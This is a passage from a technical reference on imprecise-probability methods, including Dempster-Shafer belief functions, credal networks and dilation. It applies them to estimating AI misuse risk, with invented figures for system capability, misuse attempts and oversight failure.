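The independence assumption matters more with more experts. If ten experts each assign 15% to catastrophe and the rest to ignorance, Dempster's rule gives a belief in catastrophe of 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or 80%. If they instead assign the rest to no catastrophe, the belief is about 3 in 100 million. Neither result would be justified if all ten had based their estimates on the same article, because the rule treats each estimate as independent evidence.

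*Combining Belief Functions Issued from Dependent Sources* (Cattaneo, 2003) generalizes Dempster's rule by replacing the products of the experts' weights with any joint weights that match each expert's own. Choosing among these joint weights is the same problem as choosing a joint distribution for events with known marginals. When the two experts assign their remaining weight to ignorance, the combined belief in catastrophe is the total weight of cases in which at least one of them supports it. By the Fréchet bounds, this belief can range from 0.20 to 0.35. If the remaining weight is evidence against catastrophe, the combined belief can range from 0 to 0.158.

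When the dependence is unknown, Cattaneo suggests minimizing the conflict and, if several options remain, choosing the least specific. This gives 0.20 when the remainders are treated as ignorance (0.32 under independence) and 0.158 when they are treated as evidence against (0.042 under independence). Denœux's "cautious rule" also gives 0.20 in the first case. It keeps the stronger of the two pieces of support instead of adding them, so it never counts shared evidence twice, and combining an opinion with an exact copy of itself leaves it unchanged.

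Lohn uses logarithmic pooling for experts who have interpreted the same material differently. With equal weighting, it takes the geometric mean of the experts' weights on each set and rescales the results to add up to 1. For the experts with 30% reliability, this gives (0.052, 0.248, 0.7), which lies between their two opinions, whereas Dempster's rule raised the belief above both.

However, this version of pooling handles zeros badly. Suppose the 15% expert leaves the remaining 85% to ignorance and the 20% expert treats the remaining 80% as evidence against. The triplets are (0.15, 0, 0.85) and (0.2, 0.8, 0). Only "for" gets weight from both experts, so after rescaling, the pooled belief in catastrophe is 1. Analysts who use this method should make sure that every expert leaves some weight on every set. *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Sentz and Ferson, 2002) surveys several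 other rules, but none can determine from two experts' numbers alone how much their evidence overlaps.

### The running example

The invented ranges used earlier for C, M (someone attempts misuse) and F (oversight fails) translate directly into triplets:

| Event | For | Against | Ignorance | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.66 |
| M | 0.11 | 0.70 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| F | 0.046 | 0.832 | 0.122 | 0.168 |

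The evidence establishes harm only if it supports all three events, and it leaves harm possible only if it contradicts none of them. If the three bodies of evidence are independent, belief in harm is the product of the "for" column and plausibility is the product of the last column. This gives the same range as the earlier interval product, 0.0017 to 0.033.

The three triplets concern different questions, so they do not conflict, and Dempster's and Yager's rules give the same result. If the same evaluations informed all three triplets, their independence would be doubtful. If the bodies of evidence could depend on each other in any way, belief could be as high as 0.046 and plausibility as high as 0.168.

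With less ignorance, independent evidence comes closer to meaning independent events. If the triplets are (0.5, 0.5, 0), (0.2, 0.8, 0) and (0.1, 0.9, 0), belief and plausibility are both 0.01, the product of the marginals.

### Known marginals with unknown dependence

Pearl's critique shows that the problem in this last case goes beyond the combination rule. No belief function can represent exact marginals together with complete ignorance about dependence. If P(C) is exactly 0.5, belief in C and belief in "not C" add up to 1, so every set that carries weight must lie entirely within C or entirely within "not C". The same applies to M and F, so each of these sets can contain only one combination, such as "C and M but not F". The weights therefore form a single ordinary joint distribution, which gives one probability for harm instead of the Fréchet interval [0, 0.1].

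Making the marginals slightly uncertain helps very little. If the range for each event were 0.01 wide, the gap between belief and plausibility for harm could be at most 0.03. Credal sets don't have this limitation.

In *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions*, Shafer (1992) replies that exact knowledge or firm bounds on frequencies are less common than Pearl suggests, and that belief functions are for cases in which nobody can construct a convincing probability. This is a fair description of much of the evidence about AI. But belief functions can't represent the situation of a risk analyst who has decent estimates of three separate events and no idea how they are related.

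### Evidential networks

Putting belief functions on a graph can express known dependence between events and keeps the number of weights manageable. A mass function over three yes-or-no variables can give weight to any of 255 sets of combinations, and with five variables there are over four billion such sets. An evidential network uses smaller belief functions, each covering a few related variables, and combines them step by step.

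Earlier networks described each relationship with a joint belief function over all its variables. In *Evidential Reasoning with Conditional Belief Functions*, Xu and Smets instead use conditional belief functions, which work like the rows of a Bayesian network's tables, and provide an algorithm for passing results through the graph. But *Independence, Conditionality and Structure of Dempster-Shafer Belief Functions* (2017) shows that one proposal based on directed graphs can't decompose certain belief functions that an older type of undirected network can.

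In the dependent version of the running example, M has probability 0.3 if the system is capable and 0.1 if it isn't, and oversight misses 30% of attempts to misuse a capable system. Suppose an analyst knows these conditional probabilities but has only the triplet (0.34, 0.34, 0.32) for C. The network then gives a belief in harm of 0.34 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.031, and a plausibility of 0.66 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.059. Varying P(C) between 0.34 and 0.66 gives the same range.

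The network does worse on M alone. If the analyst knows nothing about C, the probability of M must still be between 0.1 and 0.3. But belief in M counts only evidence that establishes M, and without knowing C, that requires both "if C, then M" and "if not C, then M" to hold. If the network treats these two rules as independent evidence, the belief in M is 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 and the plausibility is 1 − 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.37. Using the triplet for C narrows the range to [0.146, 0.254], which is still wider than the correct range of [0.168, 0.232].

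Pearl raised this objection with rules of strength 0.9 and 0.7. The resulting belief should be at least 0.7 but is 0.63. When every conditional and prior probability is known, the error disappears and the network matches a Bayesian one. The extra width is also harmless if the analyst only needs a safe range for M. It misleads anyone who takes 0.03 as the strength of the evidence for misuse, since misuse has a probability of at least 0.1 either way.

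### Belief and plausibility as probability bounds

For a single mass function, belief and plausibility can be treated mathematically as lower and upper probabilities. *The Logical Foundations Of Evidential Reasoning* defends this interpretation and derives a version of Dempster's rule from independence assumptions. Shafer rejects the interpretation and chose the name "belief function" partly to avoid suggesting it. If a witness who is right 90% of the time reports that a tree fell on a car, the 90% is how often witnesses like this one are right, not how often trees fall on cars.

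Combining evidence with Dempster's rule can make the bounds too narrow. In Lohn's example with 30% reliability, one expert's belief and plausibility are 0.045 and 0.745, and the other's are 0.06 and 0.76. If these were bounds on one true probability, it could be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.745. Dempster's rule gives 0.078 to 0.58, which excludes 0.7 although both experts' ranges include it. Lohn also warns that when evidence conflicts, belief and plausibility may no longer be interpretable as bounds on a probability.

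Pearl's example of three prisoners shows how the interval between belief and plausibility can disappear. Art, Bob and Carl each have a one-in-three chance of being the one executed. A guard who knows the answer, and who will never name Art, tells Art that Carl will go free. If Art is the one to die, the guard could have named either Bob or Carl, and nobody knows which name the guard would have preferred. Art's chance of execution could therefore be anything from 0 to 1/2, but Dempster's rule gives exactly 1/2 for both belief and plausibility. It would have given the same answer if the guard had named Bob, so asking the guard seems to have raised Art's risk from 1/3 to 1/2.

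Shafer replies that the guard selects the information in a biased way, which violates the independence that Dempster's rule requires. He adds that careless use of Bayes' theorem gives the same wrong answer. In a rejoinder, Pearl asks for a precise test that would forbid the rule here without forbidding it in practical systems. A similar bias could easily affect evidence about AI, for example if a developer publishes only the evaluations that its system passed.

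Pearl's deeper objection is that belief measures the probability that the evidence proves a claim, which may be very different from the probability that the claim is true. Suppose Paul wins $1,000 if Peter correctly guesses whether a sandwich is ham or turkey, and Peter guesses by tossing a fair coin. Paul has a 50% chance of winning, but his belief in winning is zero, because neither result of the toss guarantees a win while the filling is unknown. If Paul learns the filling, whichever it is, the belief rises to 0.5. Someone who acted on belief alone might therefore pay to learn the filling, even though knowing it doesn't change the chance of winning.

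A belief of 0.0005 in AI catastrophe may therefore mean only that very little evidence is strong enough to establish the claim, so it doesn't show that the risk is small. Lohn cites Pearl's praise of belief functions as a "rich language" for describing evidence, but Pearl also argues that the available methods for combining evidence can't use that richness to support decisions. He suggests using belief functions to record what people say about the evidence, then converting the results into likelihoods (how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true or false) and combining these with a prior probability.

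## Credal networks: causal graphs with sets of probabilities

A credal set can combine exact marginals with complete ignorance about dependence, which a belief function cannot do. It can also record partial knowledge, such as "misuse is at least as likely when the system is capable". But a credal set over many variables is very hard to write down. A credal network breaks it into manageable parts, as a Bayesian network does with a joint distribution. The graph stays the same, but each row of a probability table holds a credal set instead of a single distribution.

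*Thirty years of credal networks* (Mauá and Cozman, 2020) introduces the idea with a US intelligence estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia in 1951 a "serious possibility". When asked what that meant, the analysts who wrote it gave odds ranging from 20/80 to 80/20. They reasoned that an attack depended on a decision to invade, which depended on whether an assassination or a coup changed the regime. A credal network can use ranges like the one the analysts gave, whereas a Bayesian network would require a single number for each link.

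### From table entries to bounds

For a yes-or-no event, a credal set is an interval. With three or more outcomes, it can also record comparisons between their probabilities. *Tackling uncertainty in security assessment of critical infrastructures* (Misuri, Khakzad and colleagues, 2018) repeats an example about a variable with the outcomes win, draw and loss. An expert says that a win is at least as likely as a draw, a draw is at least as likely as a loss, the probability of a loss is at least 0.2, and the probability of a win is at most 0.5. These statements define a credal set with four corners, in which the probability of a win ranges from 1/3 to 0.5, a draw from 0.25 to 0.4 and a loss from 0.2 to 1/3. The three intervals alone would also allow probabilities of 0.35 for a win, 0.4 for a draw and 0.25 for a loss, which the expert ruled out by saying that a win is at least as likely as a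 draw.

In the running example, let the pace of AI progress, G, again be a shared cause of C (the system can give dangerous help), M (someone attempts misuse) and F (oversight fails). This time the analyst has only ranges, which are again invented. The probability of fast progress is between 0.4 and 0.6, and the other tables are as follows:

| Event | If progress is fast | If progress is slow |
|---|---|---|
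| C | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| M | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.05 to 0.15 |
| F | 0.1 to 0.26 | 0.01 to 0.03 |

Picking one value from each range turns the network into an ordinary Bayesian network with a single joint distribution. The strong extension of the credal network is the set of all joint distributions produced this way and all their mixtures. The network's bounds on an event are the event's lowest and highest probabilities across this set.

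Including the mixtures makes the set convex, but mixing can make independent variables dependent. Strong independence allows this because it requires independence only at the corners of the set. Including the mixtures doesn't change the bounds on the probability of harm, because the probability under a mixture always lies between the probabilities under the distributions being mixed.

Mauá and Cozman prove that the bounds always occur at a corner, where every table entry is at one end of its range. The example has seven ranges, so it has 2⁷ = 128 corners. Here there is no need to try them all. Harm becomes more likely when any entry for C, M or F rises, and also when fast progress becomes more likely, because the three events are always likelier to coincide under fast progress. The lower bound therefore uses the low end of every range, and the upper bound uses the high end:

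- Lower: 0.4 × (0.7 × 0.2 × 0.1) + 0.6 × (0.1 × 0.05 × 0.01) = 0.0056
- Upper: 0.6 × (0.9 × 0.4 × 0.26) + 0.4 × (0.3 × 0.15 × 0.03) = 0.057

The chance of harm is between about 0.6% and 5.7%. The precise shared-cause model, whose entries were the midpoints of these ranges, gave 2.2%.

### How the graph changes the range

Averaging the table over G gives ranges of 0.34 to 0.66 for C, 0.11 to 0.30 for M and 0.046 to 0.168 for F. The sections on intervals and belief functions use the same marginal ranges, so the results are directly comparable.

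| Assumption | Lower | Upper |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal ranges only, any dependence | 0 | 0.168 |
| Marginal ranges, independent events | 0.0017 | 0.033 |
| Shared-cause network | 0.0056 | 0.057 |

Without a graph, the worst case is that oversight fails only when someone is misusing a capable system, so every failure leads to harm. The network rules this out. At the network's upper bound, misuse of a capable system occurs in 23% of cases, and oversight fails in 24% of those. The network also rules out the best case without a graph, in which oversight never fails when it is needed, because even under slow progress oversight fails at least 1% of the time whatever C and M are.

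The range narrows because of the probabilities in the tables, and the arrows alone would not narrow it here. Suppose the analyst knew the three marginal ranges and knew that some yes-or-no cause accounted for all the dependence, but not how common the cause was or how strongly it acted. The cause could be a rare situation, with a probability of 0.168, in which all three events are certain. It could also push M and F in opposite directions so that they never occur together. The probability of all three events would be 0.168 in the first case and 0 in the second, so its range would still be [0, 0.168].

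The network raises both ends of the range compared with independence, because fast progress makes all three events more likely at once. The lower end rises more (3.3-fold, against 1.7-fold for the upper end) because fast progress is the less likely case there, so the events are concentrated in a smaller share of the possibilities and coincide more often than they would under independence. The range is also narrower in relative terms, with an upper bound 10 times the lower one instead of 19 times, because uncertainty about the pace of progress enters the network's calculation once. Under independence, that uncertainty widens all three marginals and so enters the product three times.

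A credal network is also more useful than the Fréchet bounds for comparing policies. If a deterrence program halved every entry for M, both ends of the network's range would halve, while the Fréchet upper bound would fall only from 0.168 to 0.15. If tests showed that oversight fails exactly 18% of the time under fast progress, the network's range would shrink to [0.010, 0.039]. Better estimates for slow progress would barely change the range.

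As with the precise model, these bounds depend on the graph being right. If oversight failed against half of all attempts to misuse a capable system under fast progress, the chance of harm could reach 0.11, nearly twice the calculated upper bound, even with the ranges in the table unchanged.

### Entries that move together

The example's tables are separately specified, so each row can take any value in its range regardless of the other rows. An analyst may have reason to rule out some of the resulting combinations. Suppose one expert puts the probability of misuse at 0.4 under fast progress and 0.15 under slow progress, while another puts it at 0.2 and 0.05. Separately specified rows would allow 0.4 and 0.05, which would make misuse eight times as likely under fast progress as under slow progress, a larger effect than either expert believes.

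In a jointly specified table (Mauá and Cozman call it "extensive"), the analyst instead lists complete tables, and the network uses one of them or a mixture. Here, the ratio between the two rows would stay between 2.7 and 4. The bounds on harm would not change, because the list includes both the all-high and the all-low table. A jointly specified table matters more for questions about effects, such as how much slower progress would reduce misuse.

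Parameter dependence usually arises between the tables of different variables, and neither kind of specification links those tables. Like interval arithmetic, the strong extension allows every combination of tables, so its bounds are safe when the parameter dependence is unknown but too wide when the analyst knows something about it.

A proof in *Probabilistic Inference in Credal Networks* (Mauá, de Campos and colleagues, 2014) uses a technique that suggests a remedy. It adds a variable solely to select which distribution applies, and leaves that variable's probability completely unknown. If two tables share such a selector, their entries must vary together. For example, one expert might think that under fast progress misuse is common but oversight good (0.4 and 0.1), and another might think the opposite (0.2 and 0.26). Choosing one expert for both entries gives a range of [0.011, 0.029]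 for harm. With separate entries the range was [0.0056, 0.057], because its upper end combined the more pessimistic half of each expert's view.

### Two meanings of independence

A missing arrow has only one meaning in a Bayesian network but several reasonable ones in a credal network, and the answer to a query can depend on which one the analyst adopts.

Strong independence suits an analyst who believes that a precise model exists, with truly independent variables, and who merely doesn't know its numbers. Epistemic irrelevance is weaker. A variable Y is epistemically irrelevant to X if learning Y leaves the credal set for X unchanged:

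credal set for X given Y = credal set for X

Learning the value of Y may still change the probability of X, as long as that probability stays within the set. De Bock's *Credal Networks under Epistemic Irrelevance* (2017) describes this as "almost" stochastic independence. This relation can hold in only one direction, so reversing an arrow may change the results.

Mauá and colleagues adapt an example from Peter Walley that shows the difference. In an AI oversight version, suppose two monitors each flag a certain kind of request with a probability between 0.5 and 0.6. If they are independent and their probabilities are p and q, they agree with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), which lies between 0.50 and 0.52. Under epistemic irrelevance in both directions, the second monitor could flag 60% of the requests that the first one flags and 50% of the rest, and they could then agree up to 5/9 of the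 time. If the second monitor instead flags 50% of the requests that the first one flags and 60% of the rest, agreement can fall to 5/11, so the full range is about [0.45, 0.56].

The chance that both monitors flag a request is between 0.25 and 0.36 under either definition, because the chain rule makes it the product of two factors that each lie between 0.5 and 0.6. The same reasoning applies to harm in the shared-cause network, where all three events must occur, and gives a range of [0.0056, 0.057] under both definitions. An analyst who only needs the probability that every step of an attack succeeds can therefore usually ignore the distinction. It matters for questions about agreement between safeguards, and it can matter for conditional probabilities.

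The width of the probability intervals limits how much dependence epistemic irrelevance allows. As the estimates become more precise, epistemic irrelevance turns into ordinary independence, so it shouldn't be relied on to protect against an arrow mistakenly left out of the graph.

### Known signs

Analysts often know the direction of an influence before they know its size. The statement "more capability never lowers misuse" becomes an inequality between two rows of a table:

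P(M given C) ≥ P(M given not C)

Suppose that misuse has a probability between 0.2 and 0.3 if the system is not capable, since most incidents so far have involved weaker systems, and between 0.1 and 0.4 if the system is capable. If C has probability 0.5 and oversight fails against 30% of attempts to misuse a capable system, the probability of harm lies between 0.015 and 0.06. Adding the sign rules out values of P(M given C) below 0.2, which raises the lower bound to 0.03. Signs like this would add nothing to the shared-cause table, because every range for fast progress already lies above the corresponding range for slow progress.

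Signs can also describe how two causes combine. "Positive additive synergy" between C and M in their effect on F means that

P(F given C and M) + P(F given neither) ≥ P(F given C only) + P(F given M only)

In other words, capability raises the failure rate of oversight at least as much when someone is attempting misuse as when nobody is. If the other three entries are 0.04, 0.1 and 0.04, as in the first network in this reference, then oversight fails against at least 10% of attempts to misuse a capable system. This bound holds even if nobody has tested oversight in that case.

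A qualitative probabilistic network records only whether each influence is positive or negative. It is easy to build, but it often contains too little information to answer the question. If capability encourages misuse and also leads developers to improve oversight, the two influences on harm have opposite signs, and the network doesn't show which is stronger. Semi-qualitative networks combine signs with numbers where these are available.

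Signs are most useful when a table has gaps. *Robust data-driven human reliability analysis using credal networks* (Morais, Estrada-Lugo and colleagues, 2021) points out that some software fills an empty row with 50%, which can greatly overstate the probability of a rare event. The paper uses the interval [0, 1] instead. A gap then widens the range for the probability of harm by the probability of the situation the empty row describes. This is harmless if that situation is much rarer than the harm, but with catastrophic risks it often isn't that rare.

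Consider AI systems with low, middle and high ability, of which only the last two can give dangerous help. Misuse of a middle-level system has probability 0.1 and misuse of a high-level one has probability 0.05. Suppose that oversight can only get worse as ability rises:

| Failure rate of oversight at low, middle and high ability | Range for harm without the sign | With the sign |
|---|---|---|
| 4%, unknown, 30% | 0.015 to 0.115 | 0.019 to 0.045 |
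| 4%, 10%, unknown | 0.010 to 0.060 | 0.015 to 0.060 |

The sign cuts the upper bound by more than half when the gap is in the middle, but it can't lower the upper bound when the gap is at the top, because no tested system is more capable than the untested one. This limits how much signs can help with frontier AI, where the newest and most capable system usually has the least data.

A wrong sign can make the range too narrow. Morais and colleagues warn that analysts often assume without justification that a factor always changes human error in the same direction. The sign for misuse seems fairly safe to assume. The sign for oversight is doubtful, since developers may watch their most capable systems most closely.

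### Computing the bounds

Trying every corner works for small networks, but 30 interval entries give more than a billion corners. When raising an entry can never lower the probability of harm, the all-low and all-high corners are enough, as in the example. In general, an entry may raise or lower the result depending on the values of other entries, and the algorithm has to search for the combination that gives each bound.

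The best-known fast method is the 2U algorithm, which Fagiuoli and Zaffalon published in 1998. It gives exact bounds under strong independence if every variable has two values and the graph is a polytree, meaning it has no loops even ignoring the direction of the arrows. Like the standard method for Bayesian networks, 2U passes messages between neighboring variables, but each message is an interval. To find the lower probability of M in the shared-cause network, it passes the range [0.4, 0.6] from G to M, tries both ends with the lower entries in M's table, and keeps the smaller result, 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.11. Two numbers are enough to summarize what a two-valued variable contributes, but a variable with three values may have a credal set with many corners, which has no such short summary.

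The restriction to polytrees is awkward for risk models. To use 2U to bound the probability of harm, an analyst would add a variable for harm with arrows from C, M and F. This creates a loop from G through C to harm and back through M. Such a loop appears in any model where one cause affects several steps that are all necessary for harm.

Other exact methods can handle loops. One adapts variable elimination, the standard way of summing out the variables of a Bayesian network one by one. The adapted version keeps a list of candidate solutions at each step and discards any that can't lead to the best answer. Another method treats the table entries as unknowns in an optimization problem and uses a general solver. It can also handle signs, because they are linear constraints on the entries. Mauá and Cozman report that such solvers are still slow and sometimes numerically unstable.

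Faster approximate methods differ in the direction of their errors, which matters for safety. Local search adjusts one variable's table at a time until no change improves the result. Every value it finds is attainable, but it may miss the true extreme, so its upper bound on harm can be too low. Outer approximations give a range that contains the true one but may be too wide. *Towards conservative inference in credal networks using belief functions* (Sangalli, Krak and De Campos, 2025) presents a fast way to obtain such ranges for chains, in which each variable directly influences only the next. The method makes use of the extra width that was a drawback of evidential networks in the previous section.

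The difficulty of the exact problem depends on the graph, the number of values each variable can take and the definition of independence used. The table summarizes results from Mauá and colleagues and from Mauá and Cozman. A tree here is a polytree in which no variable has more than one parent, and "fast" means that the time grows only polynomially with network size.

| Graph | Bayesian network | Credal, strong independence | Credal, epistemic irrelevance |
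|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, all variables yes-or-no | fast | fast | fast |
| Tree, one variable with three values | fast | NP-hard | fast |
| Polytree, up to three values each | fast | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Any graph | PP-complete | NP^PP-complete | NP^PP-hard |

The labels in the last row describe the kind of problem the algorithm has to solve. Calculating a probability in a Bayesian network is essentially a counting problem (PP), because the algorithm adds up the weights of many combinations. In a credal network, it must also search for the best corner (NP) and solve a counting problem for each candidate.

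Unless P equals NP, no efficient algorithm can give even a rough answer with a guaranteed maximum error for large polytrees in general. But if the variables have few values and the graph is not too far from a tree, one method achieves any chosen accuracy in reasonable time. AI risk models with ten or twenty events will often meet these conditions, so complexity theory is a weak argument against using credal networks for them.

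### Engineering applications

The 2018 study by Misuri and colleagues is probably the published application closest to an AI misuse model, because its attackers must get past several layers of protection. The target is a chemical storage site with eight tanks. Attackers arrive by land or water, get past the patrol, the cameras and an inner fence, plant a bomb and escape. Misuri and colleagues gave each step three illustrative weights. For evading the patrol, the weights are 0.2 for success, 0.7 for failure and 0.1 for ignorance, so the probability of success lies in the interval [0.2, 0.3]. They then analyzed the same attack with an evidential network and a credal network.

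Both methods gave a probability of success between 0.0017 and 0.0096. Misuri and colleagues conclude that the methods are mainly equivalent for forward prediction, but their test was easy. The basic steps are independent and combine only through "and" and "or", so success in any step can only help the attackers. In such models, both methods find their bounds by using all the low values and then all the high ones. The methods can differ when a table has several rows, as the previous section showed for M.

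This estimate also depends heavily on the assumption that the steps are independent. If nothing were known about their dependence, the Fréchet upper limit would be 0.3, over 30 times the reported upper bound, because the patrol and the cameras each fail with a probability of up to 0.3. One reason to worry about the difference is that an insider might be able to disable several layers at once.

The methods did differ when Misuri and colleagues worked backward from a successful attack to its likely causes. In the credal network, the probability that the attackers had breached the main gate rose from [0.1, 0.2] to [0.16, 0.36]. They first thought that evidential networks couldn't answer such questions. Misuri, Khakzad and colleagues (2020) corrected this in *Corrigendum to “Tackling uncertainty in security assessment of critical infrastructures”* and reported an evidential range of [0.21, 0.26],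 which they describe as in good agreement with the credal range. But the wider credal range is exact. The probability is 0.36 if the gate is at its weakest and the other entrances are at their strongest, and the evidential range excludes this value even though it is consistent with the inputs.

The study also shows that the software needs checking. One package correctly gave a probability of 1 that the attackers had evaded the patrol, given a successful attack. Another gave 0.18 to 0.29, because its algorithm can't handle tables that contain only zeros and ones. When Misuri and colleagues replaced these entries with 0.01 and 0.99, the two packages roughly agreed on the chance of a successful attack, but the estimate rose from below 0.01 to between 0.037 and 0.047. They take this as a sign that strict logic may be unsuitable when the analyst can't foresee all the attackers' options. A simpler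 explanation is that the replacement gave the attack several extra 1% chances of succeeding by default. This makes the fix risky in models of rare catastrophes.

Morais and colleagues applied credal networks to human error in depressurizing storage tanks on floating oil and gas installations. They broke the task into critical steps, linked possible errors to organizational, technological and personal factors, and filled the probability tables from a database of major accidents. Some combinations of factors never appeared in the database. They treated the rows for these combinations as unknown, since an unrecorded accident may still be possible. The resulting error probabilities are intervals whose width shows how much the missing data matter. An accident database leaves out the occasions when the same factors were present and nothing went wrong, so even the filled rows may overstate the danger.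 Collections of AI incidents have the same problem.

*A risk assessment of a gas pressure reduction station system with confidence* (Rafiee, Shishebori and Patelli, 2024) combines a credal network with Dempster-Shafer theory to assess worst-case accidents at a station where reliable data are scarce. Mauá and Cozman's survey also lists credal networks for finding the sources of debris flows, assessing the operational risk of banks and supporting military decisions. Many other applications are classifiers that can withhold a single answer when the evidence is weak. One such classifier, used to recognize the gestures of aluminum foundry workers, gave a single answer in more than 90% of cases, and in those cases it was more accurate than its precise counterpart.

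No published frontier AI risk model appears to use a credal network. SaferAI considered the idea for its cyber models but was concerned about the computation. That concern seems overstated for models made up mostly of steps that must all succeed, because the bounds can be found with two runs, one with every probability at its lowest value and one with every probability at its highest. A bigger obstacle is that the bounds can be very wide. If each of ten factors could be anywhere from half to double its best guess, the upper bound on their product would be about a million times the lower bound. A credal network would be more informative for a model with a few well-studied links than for one with dozens of guesses.

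### Choosing between the formalisms

As Misuri and colleagues note, intervals and p-boxes are special cases of credal sets, and a single belief function can be treated as one too. These simpler methods usually require less computation, and an analyst loses nothing by using one if it can represent everything the evidence supports. Analysts need more general credal sets mainly when variables are coupled.

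| | What it expresses | How it treats coupled variables | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | The lowest and highest value of each probability or quantity | Assumes independence or allows any dependence between events; lets repeated quantities vary separately, which can make the range too wide | Very low for safe bounds; the tightest bounds can be NP-hard |
| P-boxes | Bounds on the whole distribution of an amount, such as financial loss | Allows independence, a known sign or unknown dependence at each step; loses some joint restrictions, such as exact averages | Low for sums and products; high for simulations with many inputs |
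| Belief functions | Evidence for, evidence against and ignorance | Can encode known links, but can't combine exact marginals with unknown dependence; also needs assumptions about dependence between sources | Low for a few variables; the number of possible sets explodes without a network |
| Credal sets | Any set of distributions, including order, signs and exact averages | Can represent unknown dependence, graphs, signs and linked table entries | Low for small networks and yes-or-no polytrees; very high for large graphs with loops |

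## Learning from new evidence when its relevance is uncertain

When an evaluation, an audit or an incident report arrives, an analyst with a credal set usually applies the generalized Bayes rule: condition every distribution in the set on the evidence in the ordinary way, then take the lowest and highest results as the new bounds. For an event A and evidence E,

new lower probability of A = smallest value of P(A and E) / P(E) across the set

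and the new upper probability is the largest value. Any distribution that gave E a probability of zero drops out.

In the shared-cause network of the previous section, the pace of AI progress affects both M (someone attempts misuse) and F (oversight fails), and F has a probability between 0.046 and 0.168. Suppose an incident report shows that someone attempted misuse. This is evidence of fast progress, so the probability of fast progress rises from [0.4, 0.6] to [0.47, 0.92]. Oversight is more likely to fail under fast progress, so the range for F rises to [0.052, 0.24]. If the analyst learns instead that nobody attempted misuse, the range for F falls to [0.037, 0.165].

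The analyst has to condition each distribution in the set on the report before taking bounds. In this network, P(M and F) lies between 0.0083 and 0.064, and P(M) lies between 0.11 and 0.30. Dividing the lowest P(M and F) by the highest P(M), and the highest P(M and F) by the lowest P(M), would give a range of [0.028, 0.58] for the probability of F after the report. That range is far too wide, because no single distribution in the set combines those extremes.

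### An audit of unknown relevance

The network in this example specifies how misuse and oversight are related. Evidence often comes without that information. Suppose that oversight fails with probability exactly 0.1 and that an audit flags half of all deployments, but nobody knows how flags relate to failures. (These figures are invented too.) Let x be the probability that a deployment is flagged and its oversight fails. By the Fréchet bounds, x can be anything from 0 to 0.1. Conditioning then gives

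P(F given a flag) = x / 0.5

P(F given no flag) = (0.1 − x) / 0.5

and both range from 0 to 0.2. The analyst started with a probability of exactly 0.1 and ends with [0, 0.2], whatever the audit finds. This is called dilation: every possible result of an observation makes the range wider.

| Relation between flags and failures | x | F after a flag | F after no flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| The audit never flags a failing deployment | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
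| None | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| The audit flags every failing deployment | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |

*Demystifying Dilation*, by Pedersen and Wheeler, uses Peter Walley's textbook example of two tosses of a fair coin. The second toss may depend on the first in some unknown way. Each toss has a probability of 1/2 of landing heads, but after seeing the second, an observer can say only that the probability that the first landed heads is between 0 and 1. The same could happen with C, the event that the AI system can give dangerous help. If C has probability 0.5 and half of all systems score high on a test of unknown relevance, learning the system's score leaves the probability of C anywhere between 0 and 1.

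### The dispute over dilation

One objection is that dilation can make free information harmful. I. J. Good showed in 1967 that someone who maximizes expected value never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before deciding. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994) point out in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* that dilation conflicts with this result.

Suppose that pausing a deployment costs $15 million and a failure of oversight costs $100 million. Before the audit, continuing has an expected cost of $10 million, so the developer continues. After either result, the expected cost of continuing could be as high as $20 million, so a developer who guards against the worst case pauses, and would pay up to $5 million to avoid seeing the audit. However, a plan to continue regardless of the result costs $10 million on average under every distribution in the set. A developer who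 committed to this plan in advance would lose nothing by seeing the audit, so the loss is due at least partly to how the developer makes decisions.

The philosopher Roger White raised a different objection in 2010. In his example, an observer knows nothing about a certain claim. White writes the claim on one side of a fair coin and its denial on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side, and paints over the coin so that nobody can tell which side is heads. The coin lands with the claim facing up. This means it landed heads if and only if the claim is true, so the observer's probability of heads goes from 1/2 to [0, 1]. The same would have happened if the denial had landed facing up. White finds it strange that such an uninformative event has any effect. The result also seems to violate the Reflection Principle, which requires people's present probabilities to match the ones they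 expect to have later. An observer who knows before the toss that their probability will become [0, 1] should apparently adopt it then. Topey argues in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle* that defenders of the standard account must either find a compelling reason to reject the principle or accept a precise probability in White's case.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two replies. The first is that each distribution in the set satisfies the principle on its own. In every row of the audit table, the two later probabilities average 0.1. The second is that the two results lead to different sets, even though the bounds are the same. The distribution that gives F a probability of 0.2 after a flag gives it a probability of 0 after no flag.

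Defenders also deny that the evidence is irrelevant. In 1993, Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman proved that when dilation occurs, for each possible result, the distributions that give the new lower bound treat the event and the result as negatively correlated, and those that give the new upper bound treat them as positively correlated. Pedersen and Wheeler conclude that dilation never occurs for an observer who knows that two events are independent, and that the most startling examples depend on confusion about whether the events are independent. In *Counterexamples to Some Characterizations of Dilation* (2021), Nielsen and Stewart found errors in Pedersen and Wheeler's attempt to state exactly when dilation occurs, but this conclusion does not depend on that attempt. If every distribution in the set treats flags and failures as independent, the probability of failure stays at 0.1.

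For risk analysis, the defenders seem to be right. The 0.1 was the failure rate for deployments in general. After a flag, the analyst needs the rate for flagged deployments, which nobody has measured, and keeping the 0.1 would mean assuming that flags are unrelated to failure. Analysts who agreed on 0.1 but disagreed about the audit would also reasonably disagree after seeing its result. But the critics are right that the width of a range is a poor measure of the amount of evidence behind it, since here the range was narrowest when the analyst knew least about the particular deployment.

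Some researchers would rather change the updating rule. Henry Kyburg's theory of evidential probability uses the most precise estimate available, which here means keeping the 0.1, although this conflicts with Bayesian conditioning. *Constriction for sets of probabilities* (2023) gives dilation as one reason to study rules that can narrow a range instead. *Fixed Points and Envelope Dynamics on Credal Hyperspaces* (2025) notes that no single operation deserves to be called "the" update, and that alternatives can have their own problems, such as sure loss.

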